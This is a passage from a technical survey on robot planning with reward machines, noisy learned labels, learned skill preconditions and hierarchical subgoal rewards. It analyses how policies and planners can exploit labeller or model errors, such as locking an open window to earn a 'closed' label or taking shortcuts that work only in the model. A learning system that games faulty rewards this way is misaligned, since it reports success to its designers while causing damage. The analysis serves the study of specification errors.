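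Goal misgeneralization doesn't fit either, because these policies already failed in the environment they trained in.

In every task, TDM performed nearly as well as a policy that used the true labels. However, its model has to predict the states of one particular machine, so every new task needs new training data with true machine states, and some transitions may be too rare to learn. Naive and IBU can use a ready-made labeller, but both can fail even when the labeller is ideal. In Traffic Light, GPT-4o with no task-specific training was nearly as useful to them as a custom classifier.

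### When the labels also pay the reward

A simulator can easily provide true rewards, but in a real kitchen, the system that would have to compute them is usually the one that produces the noisy labels.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, remove the true reward altogether. They train a classifier $\hat{L}$ on a fixed set of correctly labelled trajectories. For a new task, the policy explores the environment freely. After each action, $\hat{L}$ labels the new environment state, the reward machine uses that label to update its own state and output a reward, and the policy learns from that reward. The true task consists of the environment, the machine and the true labelling function $L^*$. The policy instead solves what they call a surrogate task, which replaces $L^*$ with $\hat{L}$.

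Mistaken labels can create a misspecified goal, as with the detector that accepts a glass on the rim. The classifier's accuracy on its training data is only limited evidence that its labels will be right, because the policy may reach states that the data didn't cover.

If IBU's belief determined the reward, the same wandering in Li and colleagues' Kitchen task would have a different cause. A robot that spent ten steps in the foyer and then left would collect about 0.95 of the reward of 1 and avoid the small penalties for opening the kitchen door and doing each chore. The reward would then encourage wandering, and more training would make the robot better at it.

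Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, built a full system in which noisy labels both track and pay. A language model writes the propositions and the reward machine from a task description, and a vision-language model labels the images. (Gemma-4-31B did both jobs.) The system maintains a belief over the machine's states, but it is more careful than IBU:

$$\tilde{u}_t[u'] \propto \sum_{u} \tilde{u}_{t-1}[u] \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\;\mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u']\;P(\tilde{L} \mid L).$$

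Here $\tilde{L}$ is the vision-language model's label and $L$ ranges over the possible true labels. The factor $P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$ comes from measured error rates for each proposition, so an unreliable proposition barely changes the belief. The prior $P(L \mid u)$ encodes which propositions can occur together. In one gridworld, for instance, every object has both a colour and a shape. Parac and Ardon work through a case with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If the model outputs "red" without any shape, 94% of the belief stays on "not there yet", whereas Naive would have declared the task complete. If it outputs "red" and "circle", 84% of the belief moves to "complete".

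The reward at each step is the change in the expected total that the machine has paid so far. Let $G_t$ be that total under true labels. Then

$$r_t = E[G_t \mid \text{labels so far}] - E[G_{t-1} \mid \text{labels one step earlier}].$$

When the rewards are added up over an episode, everything cancels except the final expectation. Leaving aside discounting and a shaping term that doesn't change the best policy, training therefore rewards ending the episode with labels that make success look likely. This matches the task when the labels are good, but may not otherwise.

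### What the RM-VLM results measure

In 120 runs over 12 tasks, the language model wrote 114 reward machines equivalent to an expert's reference. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. A program can detect these errors, unlike many of the wrong PDDL goals described earlier. When the language model received the reference propositions, it got all 120 machines right.

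However, Parac and Ardon did not train the policies on these machines. They used propositions, machines and priors written by experts. The success rates therefore measure the effect of wrong labels on a correct machine, not the performance of the whole path from a sentence to a robot's behaviour. The experiments also used some true information elsewhere. The researchers took the error rates from correctly labelled trajectories, and for each run they kept the version of the policy that did best in trial episodes. If a policy had started to exploit the labels late in training, this selection could have hidden it.

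The hardest labels came from a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. The policies trained on a fixed dataset, with an algorithm called Implicit Q-Learning. These are the success rates:

| Task | Naive | IBU | Full belief | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
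| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

(The Naive and IBU versions ran on simpler machines without the extra unlocking states, so the tracking rule isn't the only difference.)

Wrong labels cut the success rate by almost half on Parac and Ardon's closing task, Close+Lock, the only task that requires detecting a closed drawer and window. The classifier that labelled images during evaluation was right about whether the window was fully open only 58% of the time, while always answering "not open" would have been right 64% of the time. The classifier missed 62% of the open windows, and in this simulator the robot can press the lock button while the window is still open. A policy could therefore lock an open window and receive the label "closed and locked".

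The success rates don't show how often this happened, and one result suggests that it wasn't the main problem. With a different learning algorithm, Flow Q-Learning, success on Close+Lock rose from 0.53 to 0.92 on the same label-based reward. If locking an open window had clearly paid best, a learner that followed the reward more closely should have done worse on the true task. Most of the loss with Implicit Q-Learning thus looks like a capability failure, in which a noisy reward made the right behaviour harder to learn. (Flow Q-Learning isn't better in general. It did worse on both cube tasks.)

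This is only weak evidence that label-based rewards are safe to optimise. Both algorithms learned from a fixed dataset and stayed fairly close to the behaviour in it, so they had little chance to discover new ways to exploit the labeller's errors. Parac and Ardon also trained policies that explored freely, but only in the gridworld, where the classifier was almost perfect and left few errors to exploit. A stronger test would let a policy explore freely under a poor labeller, where exploitation is a greater concern.

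It is also surprising that the opening task reached 0.98 with such inaccurate window labels. The errors may cluster in images that matter less, such as those of half-open windows. The robot also has to release the locks first, and their labels were 98% accurate.

### A 2% error rate

In the gridworld, Parac and Ardon added errors on purpose by flipping each proposition's label with a fixed probability. One task was to visit all six objects, with red before blue and blue before green. The table gives the success rates:

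| Flip rate | Naive | IBU | Full belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

When each label has a 2% chance of flipping, an average episode in the dataset, with 47 steps and five labels per step, has less than a 1% chance of containing no flips. Many flips do no harm because the machine's next transition doesn't depend on the flipped proposition, but Naive's state still went wrong in 46% of the episodes at this rate. On another task, which included avoiding triangles, success at 2% was 0.70 with Naive, 0.75 with IBU and 0.85 with the full belief.

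The full belief needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate. When the true rate was 5%, assuming 2.5% did no damage, but assuming 10% reduced success to zero because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

These flips are independent, which is the mildest kind of reward error, because no place or posture produces them reliably and a policy can't learn to trigger them. A detector that accepts every glass on the rim may have a lower average error rate and still be more dangerous, since the same action produces the false label every time.

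### Learning the machine from noisy labels

So far a person or a language model has written the machine. Parac and colleagues, whose coffee-and-office task appeared in the background section, learn it from experience with a method called Prob-IRM. The first version, by Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, was limited to gridworlds. The 2026 version also handles continuous movement. It works as follows:

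1. The robot acts and records a probability for each proposition at each step. It also learns the true outcome of the episode: goal reached, dead end or unfinished.
2. The method samples ten definite label sequences from each noisy record.
3. A logic-learning program searches for a machine that is short and classifies most of these sequences correctly. Each sequence it gets wrong adds a penalty, so it can ignore rare ones that are probably noise.
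4. The policy trains on the new machine, with IBU as the tracking rule. Apart from shaping, its reward is the rise in the belief that the task is complete, minus the rise in the belief that it has failed.
5. If the final beliefs disagree too much with the true outcomes on average, the method learns a new machine.

The policy's reward is therefore computed from noisy labels, and the true outcomes affect it through the learned machine. This gives some protection against gaming. If the robot finds a sequence of labels that looks like success but isn't, the true outcome marks that episode as unfinished, and the sequence becomes an example that the next machine should reject. But the next machine reads the same labels, so if a glass on the rim and a glass in the sink produce identical sequences, no machine can distinguish them. The method also assumes that somebody, perhaps a human supervisor,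 always knows whether the goal was reached, and a robot's designer often lacks that information.

In the main experiments, where only the sensors for the first required event were noisy, Prob-IRM performed about as well as a correct handwritten machine on most tasks but took longer to train. When the task was to visit places in order and sensor confidence was 80%, performance held up for three places, started to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Longer tasks leave fewer error-free records to learn from.

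When all three relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. The handwritten machine is correct, and it can go straight from the start to "complete" if coffee and office appear together. With noisy sensors, a little probability moves along that transition at every step, and training ends an episode once the belief in a final state reaches 50%. Many episodes therefore ended before the robot had done anything useful. In the learned machine, that belief built up more slowly. When labels are unreliable, an accurate statement of the task isn't necessarily the best one to train on.

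Prob-IRM inherits IBU's problem with correlated errors. Parac and colleagues give the example of a robot that pushes against a wall beside the coffee machine. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 while it stays on the same square. This rise is justified if each reading has independent random noise, but not if the square always produces the same reading, because repeated readings then add no evidence. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their experiments, but a camera with a fixed view is closer to the second case.

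The learned reward machine can also leave out a step. If the task is to get coffee and then reach the office, but the only route to the office passes the coffee machine, "reach the office" fits every record, so the reward machine omits the coffee step.

### Where the labels come from

Another way to avoid noisy labels is to compute them from the simulator. Parac and Ardon describe ARM-FM, a 2025 system in which a foundation model writes the reward machine and also writes the labelling function as code, based on the environment's source code. The systems in this section differ mainly in what produces the labels and what the policy's reward depends on:

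| System | Source of the labels | Source of the policy's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues' trackers (2024) | Trained classifiers | True labels |
| ARM-FM | Code based on the environment's source code | The same code's labels |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | A classifier trained on correctly labelled trajectories | The classifier's labels, treated as correct |
| RM-VLM | A vision-language model, or a classifier trained on its labels | A belief that allows for label errors |
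| Prob-IRM | Simulated noisy sensors | A belief over a machine learned with true outcomes |

Code that reads the simulator's internal state avoids camera noise, but it can't be used in a real kitchen. The code can also define a proposition badly. Suppose it counts a glass as in the sink whenever the glass's coordinates lie inside the sink's outline, seen from above. Every label would match that definition, but a glass balanced on the inner edge of the rim would still earn the full reward every time.

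## Skill preconditions and effects

Even with correct labels for the current state, a planner has to predict what each trained skill will do, and that behaviour isn't written down anywhere. Suppose the kitchen robot's `pick-up` skill is a neural network trained on dry glasses. The domain file requires only that the glass is on the table and the hand is empty. Both conditions can hold when the glass is wet, so the planner still uses `pick-up`, and the glass slips.

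An engineer or a language model can write a skill's description, or the robot can derive one by running the skill. The theory behind deriving descriptions this way also defines what a correct description must contain.

### Which symbols a set of skills needs

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) start with a fixed set of skills and ask what a planner must know about them. They define a symbol as a name for a set of physical states, together with a classifier that tests whether a state belongs to the set. The planner has to decide whether the robot is certain to be able to carry out a sequence of skills from every state in a starting set $Z$.

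For this it needs each option's initiation set $I_o$. It also needs the option's *image*, the set of states in which the robot might end up after running $o$ from somewhere in a set $X$:

$$Im(X, o) = \{s' : P(s' \mid s, o) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in X\}.$$

Let $Z_0 = Z$ and compute $Z_j = Im(Z_{j-1}, o_j)$ for each option in turn. The robot can execute the plan $o_1, \dots, o_n$ with certainty if and only if

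$$Z_{j-1} \subseteq I_{o_j} \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, n.$$

Every state in which one skill can end must lie inside the next skill's initiation set. The same condition covers the goal if the planner treats it as a final skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states.

Symbols for the initiation sets and images are therefore sufficient to decide whether a plan can be executed. They are also necessary, because a plan can be executed if and only if it passes the test, so any other representation that always gives the right answer must express the same conditions.

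For example, the skill `carry` moves a held glass to the sink, and the skill `lower` sets it down. Let $x$ be the horizontal distance in centimetres from the glass to the middle of the sink.

1. The robot starts with the glass in its hand and $x$ between 40 and 80. `carry` works from any distance up to 100, so the starting set lies inside its initiation set.
2. `carry` stops with $x$ somewhere between 0 and 6. `lower` works for any $x$ up to 8, so the plan passes again.
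3. `lower` leaves the glass standing at most 9 cm from the middle. The basin extends to 15 cm, so every end state is a goal state.

If an engineer retrains `carry` to be faster and it then stops anywhere between 0 and 10, the plan fails the test. Most runs would still succeed, but the test requires every possible stopping point to lie between 0 and 8.

Images can be arbitrarily hard to compute, so Konidaris and colleagues concentrate on skills with simple ones. Such a skill drives some variables into a target range, whatever their earlier values, and leaves all the others alone. The list of variables it changes is its *mask*. To compute the image, the planner forgets the old values of the masked variables, keeps everything else it knew, and adds the target range. After `carry`, for example, it no longer assumes that the glass is where it used to be, but it still assumes that the plate is.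 If the arm in fact nudges the plate and the mask leaves this out, the planner goes on using the plate's old position. (Some skills have no single target range. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) gives the example of opening doors, which a designer can split into one option per door.)

For skills of this kind, a program can convert the precondition and effect sets into a PDDL domain file without more data. The robot can then learn skills on top of that domain and repeat the process. Konidaris (2015) observes in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that the resulting hierarchy has the downward refinement property, which Bacchus and Yang found to be rare in practice. But this depends on the sets being exact, and a robot has to estimate them.

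### Learning the sets from experience

*Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the procedure with a row of six light bulbs. Touching the first bulb turns it on. Touching any of the next four bulbs turns it on only if the bulb before it is on. Touching the sixth bulb turns it on and turns off all the others.

The robot practises each skill until it no longer fails. One classifier then learns the initiation set from states in which the skill worked and states in which it never did. Another learns the effect set by separating states after a successful run from states before a run. For the third bulb, this produces the correct rule that the skill turns it on if the second bulb is on.

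The sixth bulb shows a weakness of this procedure. "The sixth bulb is on" is enough to separate the states after the skill from the states before it, so the classifier records nothing else. Because of the mask, the planner can no longer assume that the other five bulbs are lit. But the vocabulary has no symbol for a bulb being off, even though the skill always switches five of them off. Oddi and colleagues warn that decision trees can produce sets much larger than the data suggest, because a tree only has to separate the examples it was given.

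Konidaris and colleagues encountered a similar problem in a computer game with ladders, doors and ledges. All the successful examples of climbing down the top ladder came from one open cell near the top of the screen, and the other examples came from lower down. The classifier therefore predicted that the skill works wherever the player is high enough, including inside solid concrete. This did no harm, because the player could never get there. Konidaris and colleagues expect an agent to unlearn such an error quickly in places it can reach, but it would do so by trying the skill and failing. Such failures do little harm in a game, but a robot learning this way in a kitchen may break a glass.

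Small errors in a learned model can also make the planner reject plans that work. In another of their simulations, moving a hand over an object leaves the hand within 0.05 units of it, and using the object requires the hand to be within exactly that range. The planner rejects this sequence if the learned effect set is slightly too wide or the learned initiation set is slightly too narrow.

Konidaris and colleagues therefore replace the sets with probabilities. The planner estimates the chance that each skill can start, given that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiplies these chances. If the retrained `carry` is equally likely to stop anywhere between 0 and 10 cm, `lower` can start 80% of the time, so the plan scores 0.8 instead of being rejected. A description can also list several outcomes. In the game, jumping left from a certain block lands the player on a ledge with probability 0.53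 and on the floor with probability 0.47.

The game's planner still rounded some of these numbers. When the estimated chance that a skill could start was above 95%, the planner treated it as 100%. The shortest solution takes 42 skills. If each could really start only 96% of the time, the plan would succeed about 18% of the time ($0.96^{42}$), but the planner would treat every start as certain.

Experience can also reveal preconditions that a modeller might miss. Konidaris and colleagues had a two-armed robot move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. When the lamp inside the cupboard was on, it was too bright for the robot to see the bottle, and the open cupboard door blocked the lamp's switch. The robot therefore had to turn off the lamp before opening the cupboard. Nobody had programmed this constraint into the skills. The robot learned symbols from depth images, map positions and joint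 angles, and then used those symbols to plan.

### The contract between a description and a skill

A designer can also start with the symbols and train skills to match them. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* by Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022), a person supplies the predicates and the robot learns each skill from demonstrations. A skill has three parts: an operator with preconditions and effects, a sampler that proposes an exact physical target state, and a policy that moves the robot towards it. The sampler is needed because many physical states match the same symbolic facts. For example, a robot can hold a stick at the end or in the middle.

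Silver and colleagues define a contract between the three parts. In every physical state $x$ where the preconditions hold, the sampler should propose a state $x'$ in which exactly the facts predicted by the operator are true, and the policy should lead from $x$ to $x'$. A description can be wrong in four ways. A precondition that is too strong leaves the contract intact, because the contract covers only states where the preconditions hold, but the other three errors break it:

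| Error in the description | Example in the kitchen | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precondition too weak | `pick-up` does not require a dry glass. | The planner uses the skill where it fails. |
| Precondition too strong | `pick-up` requires an empty glass, though it also works on full ones. | The planner takes a detour or finds no plan. |
| Missing effect | `pick-up` also pushes a cupboard door open with the elbow. | Later steps start from a state that the planner did not predict. |
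| Effect only sometimes achieved | `put-in-sink` leaves one glass in ten on the rim. | The planner continues as if the glass were in the sink. |

The rule that Silver and colleagues use to learn preconditions can produce both of the first two errors. It collects the facts that were true at the start of every demonstration of the skill, and some of these may be coincidences. If a fact is irrelevant to the skill but true in 99% of scenes, it has a 37% chance of being true in all of 100 independent demonstrations, and the robot would then treat it as a requirement. More demonstrations can only remove such facts.

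Preconditions can also be too weak in ways that more demonstrations do not fix. The rule records only facts that are true, so "the glass is not wet" cannot become a precondition unless the vocabulary has a predicate such as `dry`. The rule also discards facts about objects that the skill does not affect, so the preconditions would not cover a jug standing in front of the glass. And since every demonstration succeeds, none shows the conditions under which the skill fails.

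A precondition that is too strong is also harder to detect than one that is too weak. A robot discovers a weak precondition when the skill fails, but it may never discover one that is too strong, because the planner never uses the skill in the states that the precondition wrongly excludes.

Silver and colleagues assume that the facts given to their planner leave out things that matter. In one of their environments, a robot presses buttons with its gripper or with a stick, and no predicate records which buttons the gripper can reach. The planner may first propose pressing every button with the gripper. When this plan fails in a simulator, the planner eventually tries another that uses the stick. This makes an incomplete description fairly harmless, since a bad plan wastes only computing time. But the method needs a simulator that predicts the result of every motor command, and a simulator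 for a real kitchen would have to model details such as the slipperiness of wet glass.

### Effects that appear one level down

Missing effects are especially likely when one action stands for several smaller ones. In *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a domain with a few high-level actions and then breaks each into lower-level steps. In one example, the high-level action `pick-up` has a single effect, that the robot grasps the object. Its lower-level steps also leave a drawer open and the gripper closed. If the next action is `close-gripper`, which requires that the gripper not already be closed, the plan is valid at the upper level but fails at the lower one.

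The system finds such mismatches by running the steps in a simulator and comparing the facts that changed with the effects listed for the high-level action. The language model then corrects the list. GPT-4o-mini could usually add changes to the object the action was about, but it struggled with changes to other objects, such as the drawer. The drawer is not one of the action's parameters, so the model has to add a parameter before it can mention the drawer. The simulator checks only predicates for which it has a classifier, so predicates the language model invented stay unchecked.

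The corrected descriptions were fairly accurate. In a household domain with 22 skills, descriptions written with GPT-4.1-mini had on average 0.8 wrong preconditions and 0.2 wrong effects per task. An earlier method averaged 7.3 and 1.3, but it had no simulator, and Kienle and colleagues ran it without the human corrections it was designed to use. More accurate descriptions did not always lead to more solved tasks. Kienle and colleagues' system solved 13 of the 24 household tasks, as many as a language model that wrote plans directly and received the simulator's feedback. On logistics problems, their system solved 20 of 21 and the language model solved 17.

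If the description of `pick-up` is corrected to list the open drawer as an effect, the planner will correctly predict that the drawer will be open, but it will close the drawer only if a later action or the goal requires it.

### Why search finds the errors

A planner does not use its model at random. It looks through many possible plans for one that the model approves, so it is likely to find places where the model is wrong. Suppose it considers $N$ plans that would fail in reality, and each has an independent chance $p$ of looking feasible. The chance that at least one of them looks feasible is $1 - (1-p)^N$:

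| Infeasible plans considered | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% |

If all 50 infeasible plans have a lower cost than the best plan that works, a planner that minimises cost will return an infeasible plan 92% of the time, even if its model judges 95% of them correctly. Infeasible plans often look lower in cost because they skip the steps that a missing precondition would have required. For example, drying a glass, picking it up and putting it in the sink takes three actions, but a planner without the precondition that the glass is dry will include only the last two.

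Wrongly rejecting a good plan usually does less harm than wrongly accepting a bad one, because the planner can often find another good plan. So even if the model makes both errors equally often, most of the resulting plans can still be too optimistic.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. If all 50 plans depend on the same description of `pick-up`, they tend to all look feasible or all look infeasible, and the chance of a false approval may be close to 5%. If a plan is falsely approved, though, trying the next one may not help, since it probably depends on the same description.

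The test for misspecification is whether a better optimiser makes the outcome worse. This test needs care here because a faster search can worsen the outcome even when the person's goal is correct, by finding a shortcut sooner that works only in the model. The planner has in effect received a different objective, which is to find an efficient plan that works in the model. Improving the skill descriptions brings this objective closer to what the person wanted, without changing the goal formula.

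Direct evidence for this effect is mixed. Kienle and colleagues say that classical planners can exploit flaws in a generated domain, and they tested whether showing the language model a classical planner's plan helps. The planner's suggestions hurt in one of the four comparisons, where GPT-4.1-mini, without a domain description, solved 15 of 21 logistics tasks with the suggestions and 20 without them. They helped in the other three, though in two of those by a single task. GPT-4o-mini with a domain description improved the most, solving 7 tasks instead of 1. For a weak language model, the benefit of the planner's search apparently outweighs the harm from its false shortcuts.

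### Inventing predicates to explain failures

Impossible tasks provide a cleaner test, because any plan a planner returns for one must rely on an error in the skill descriptions or in the facts. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) includes such tasks in its evaluation of a system that learns its own predicates from camera images.

The robot starts with working skills and no symbols. It can tell whether each attempt succeeds but doesn't know why. The system repeats three steps:

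1. A foundation model (here GPT-5) proposes sequences of skills to try. The system favours sequences that mix predicted successes with predicted failures and that contain pairs of skills it has rarely tried in succession.
2. The system looks for pairs of attempts that its current model cannot tell apart. In one kind of pair, the model predicted success for both attempts and only one succeeded. In the other, one attempt succeeded and one failed, but the same facts changed in both. The foundation model sees the pair and proposes a predicate that would distinguish them. The system keeps the predicate if it also helps to explain the rest of the data.
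3. The system groups successful attempts by the facts that changed, and uses the facts shared by all the starting states in a group as preconditions.

The last step resembles the rule that Silver and colleagues use, except that failures count as evidence too. Because the robot also tries skills it expects to fail, it may discover preconditions that are too strong.

The main simulated test was a kitchen with five skills and six objects:

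| Source of the model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Impossible tasks recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Foundation model inventing predicates in batches | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |

The simulator's own predicates describe every state unambiguously, yet the model built on them produced plans for more than half of the impossible tasks. Correct facts about the present evidently do not guarantee correct preconditions, perhaps because the system can learn a condition such as "nothing is on top" only if that condition has its own predicate. The last column is not enough by itself, because the version with random exploration recognised every impossible task but could solve hardly any possible ones.

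Retrying seldom helped on hard tasks, where the average number of plans attempted was 6.3. An unsolved task apparently counts as ten attempts, so the 60% of tasks that remained unsolved account for 6.0 of that average. The system therefore solved a hard task almost immediately or not at all. Errors shared by many plans would produce this pattern, but so would a planner that often found no plan to try.

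With a real robot arm, SkillWrapper recognised only 67% of the impossible tasks, and the expert's model recognised 47%. These figures come from just five impossible tasks and three runs. A hand-written model can fail this test if the system misreads the image of the start or the goal, so some of these errors probably come from perception rather than the skill descriptions.

Yang and colleagues also prove two guarantees. Once the system has resolved every pair it could not tell apart, its model is consistent with every attempt it has observed. As the robot gathers more data, the model's average error on the attempts the robot makes while exploring tends to zero, provided that the foundation model labels the images correctly and a correct model is among the candidates. A low average error during exploration limits the problem but does not remove it, because a planner that searches for the optimal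 plan may depend on just those rare states where the model is still wrong.

### Removing what the planner knows about preconditions

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much preconditions contribute to planning, using a simulated arm that rearranges six blocks. A learned world model predicts the result of a whole skill in one step. The planner searches for a sequence of skills whose predicted result is close to the goal, executes the first skill, observes the scene and plans again.

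A skill can be named in several ways. The one that uses the most human knowledge is a symbolic label, such as "stack this block on that one", with hand-written preconditions and effects. Another is a code learned from demonstrations that indicates which block moves and where it goes. This code has no written preconditions. Instead, a classifier estimates from the predicted scene whether the skill would work there.

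Using the symbolic label, the full system solved 93% to 96% of tasks that needed up to six skills. Using the learned code, it did about as well on tasks with one skill, at 92%, but its success rate was half to three quarters of the label's on tasks with two to five. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues then removed the knowledge of preconditions and left the world model and the search unchanged. The planner could now propose any label whose block and target existed, including moving a block from under another one. Success with the label fell by 10 to 47 percentage points, depending on the length of the task. Success with the learned code fell by 2 to 13 points when they removed the classifier. Without knowledge of preconditions, the two methods performed almost equally well.

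Most of the label's advantage on short tasks thus came from preconditions, the rules about when a skill applies. Removing them also removed the symbolic effects, so preconditions alone may account for somewhat less than 47 points. They were also far from sufficient, since a robot that chose randomly among valid labels solved no tasks.

The learned classifier probably contributed less because it was less accurate. It ranked a code that would work above one that would not 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. At that accuracy, many impossible skills still reach the search.

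The drop could plausibly have come from the planner exploiting false predictions, since the world model learned from skills the robot had executed and may predict badly for skills that cannot work. The study does not show this directly. On tasks with more than six skills, success declined even with correct preconditions, because the search discarded necessary moves that did not immediately bring the scene closer to the goal.

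### Executable and acceptable

An initiation set contains the states from which a skill can be executed, whether or not executing it there is acceptable. The kitchen robot starts `put-in-sink` from a state in the skill's initiation set and the heavy plate ends up where it should, but the robot sets it on top of the glass, which cracks.

Methods that derive symbols from skills may not represent the crack at all. Konidaris and colleagues allow a description to ignore differences between end states if those differences never affect whether another skill can run. If the robot can pick up a cracked glass as easily as an intact one, the planner can treat the two as the same. Yang and colleagues found that their system invented predicates mainly to explain preconditions, because an effect usually needs representing only when another skill depends on it. Their second test for ambiguous pairs adds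 effects that no other skill needs but that distinguish success from failure, such as spread peanut butter. No other skill depends on the crack, and `put-in-sink` counts as successful with or without it, so the system has no failure that would lead it to invent `broken`.

*Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) sets a stricter standard. The abstract state must contain enough information to predict both whether each skill can run and its full physical result. A perfect abstraction of this kind would keep the crack, because a cracked glass stays cracked. But the paper deliberately places no condition on the reward, so that the same model can serve many tasks. This is sensible for a reusable model, but somebody still has to specify that cracks are bad.

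An engineer might narrow the initiation set so that `put-in-sink` cannot start when there is a glass underneath. The planner would then avoid the crack. But if the system keeps learning from its own attempts, any attempt that puts a plate on a glass and counts as successful is evidence that the precondition is too strong, and the next update may remove it.

The restriction would last longer if the engineer redefined success so that a run in which something breaks counts as a failure. SkillWrapper would then have pairs of attempts to explain, and the foundation model might propose a predicate such as "there is a glass underneath". However, the planner could no longer distinguish what the robot cannot do from what it should not do. If someone asked for the plate to go into an occupied sink, the planner would report that no plan exists, when it would be more useful to move the glass first or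 ask.

Keeping two separate conditions avoids this. The initiation set can still record where the skill works, while the engineer writes a separate formula for states the plan must never enter, of the kind that Steinmetz and colleagues' planners accept. Further practice would then update only the initiation set. The formula still depends on a domain model that predicts the breakage.

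## Subgoals and the rewards that train each skill

Even if the robot grounds every symbol correctly, dividing a task into skills can change what it pursues. Each skill is trained on its own reward, and the best policy for that reward may not be part of the best policy for the whole task.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal elsewhere in the building. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 steps from the goal. The far door is 5 steps from the robot and 4 steps from the goal. An engineer splits the task into two skills, `exit-room` and `go-to-goal`, and trains each to finish in as few steps as possible. `exit-room` learns to use the near door, `go-to-goal` takes the shortest route from there, and the trip takes 13 steps instead of the 9 it would take through the far door. More training won't help, because both skills are already optimal for their own rewards.

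### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, analyses this problem with a similar example of a room with two doors. In MAXQ, each subtask has a stopping condition, a set of permitted actions (which can include other subtasks) and a *pseudo-reward*. The pseudo-reward is a number representing how desirable each possible stopping state is. A subtask trains on the task's ordinary reward until it stops, plus the pseudo-reward for the state where it stops.

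Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the result:

- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the most reward of all the policies that fit the given division into subtasks.
- In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

The 9-step route fits the division, since `exit-room` may use either door, so it is hierarchically optimal. The 13-step route is only recursively optimal. If every step costs 1, the pseudo-rewards at the doors decide which route `exit-room` learns:

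| Pseudo-reward at the near and far door | Score for the near door | Score for the far door | Whole trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | −3 | −5 | 13 steps |
| −10 and −4 | −13 | −9 | 9 steps |

In the second row, each door's pseudo-reward is the true penalty for the rest of the trip. A rough estimate would also work, because the robot chooses the far door whenever its pseudo-reward is more than 2 above the near door's. Either way, the engineer has to know what comes after the exit. Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because it doesn't require this knowledge, so a robot can learn a skill once and reuse it in many tasks. An earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin corrects the estimates automatically, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly and may be no faster than learning without subtasks.

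The engineer can also define several versions of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and let the upper level choose among them. With one skill for each door, the upper level can learn that the far door is better.

Dietterich notes that the problem doesn't arise when a subtask can stop in only one state. But many physical states satisfy a planner effect like `in-sink`, even though it may look like a single outcome, and some of them make the next step much harder.

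Stopping conditions can also cause errors. In Dietterich's example, a programmer might let the subtask for the second room end successfully when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever.

### When the lost steps are damage

Now suppose the near door opens onto a narrow corridor where the robot can't avoid knocking over a vase. The engineer writes a correct reward for the whole task, with −1 for each step and −100 for a broken vase. The total reward is −113 through the near door and −9 through the far door. But `exit-room` still uses the near door, because the vase breaks after that skill has stopped. `go-to-goal` trains on the −100, but it starts in the corridor, where every route breaks the vase.

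In MAXQ, subtasks also train on the ordinary reward, so `exit-room` would be penalized for breaking a vase inside the room. It would not be penalized for making damage unavoidable if a later subtask causes that damage. A skill that trains only on a success signal isn't penalized even for damage during its own part of the task, as with the `pick-up` policy that flicks the glass off the table.

The subgoal reward is misspecified in both versions of the example, because further training makes `exit-room` choose the near door more reliably. In the first version, this wastes four steps. The misspecification becomes an alignment problem when the reward omits a cost that the person would never trade for speed. The problem is also easy to misdiagnose. The vase breaks during `go-to-goal`, so an engineer might raise that skill's penalty for breakage, but this changes nothing because the harmful choice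 was made earlier, in `exit-room`.

### Hierarchical learning over a reward machine

A reward machine divides a task into stages, so it is natural to train one skill for each. The hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues trains a separate option for each transition between machine states. Each option receives a bonus for causing its transition and then stops. A higher-level policy chooses among the options and trains on the machine's actual reward.

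This method inherits the problem of the two doors. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two kinds of training value them differently:

| What training rewards | Near coffee machine | Far coffee machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bonus of 1 for getting coffee | 0.81 | 0.66 |
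| A reward of 1 for delivering it | 0.28 | 0.43 |

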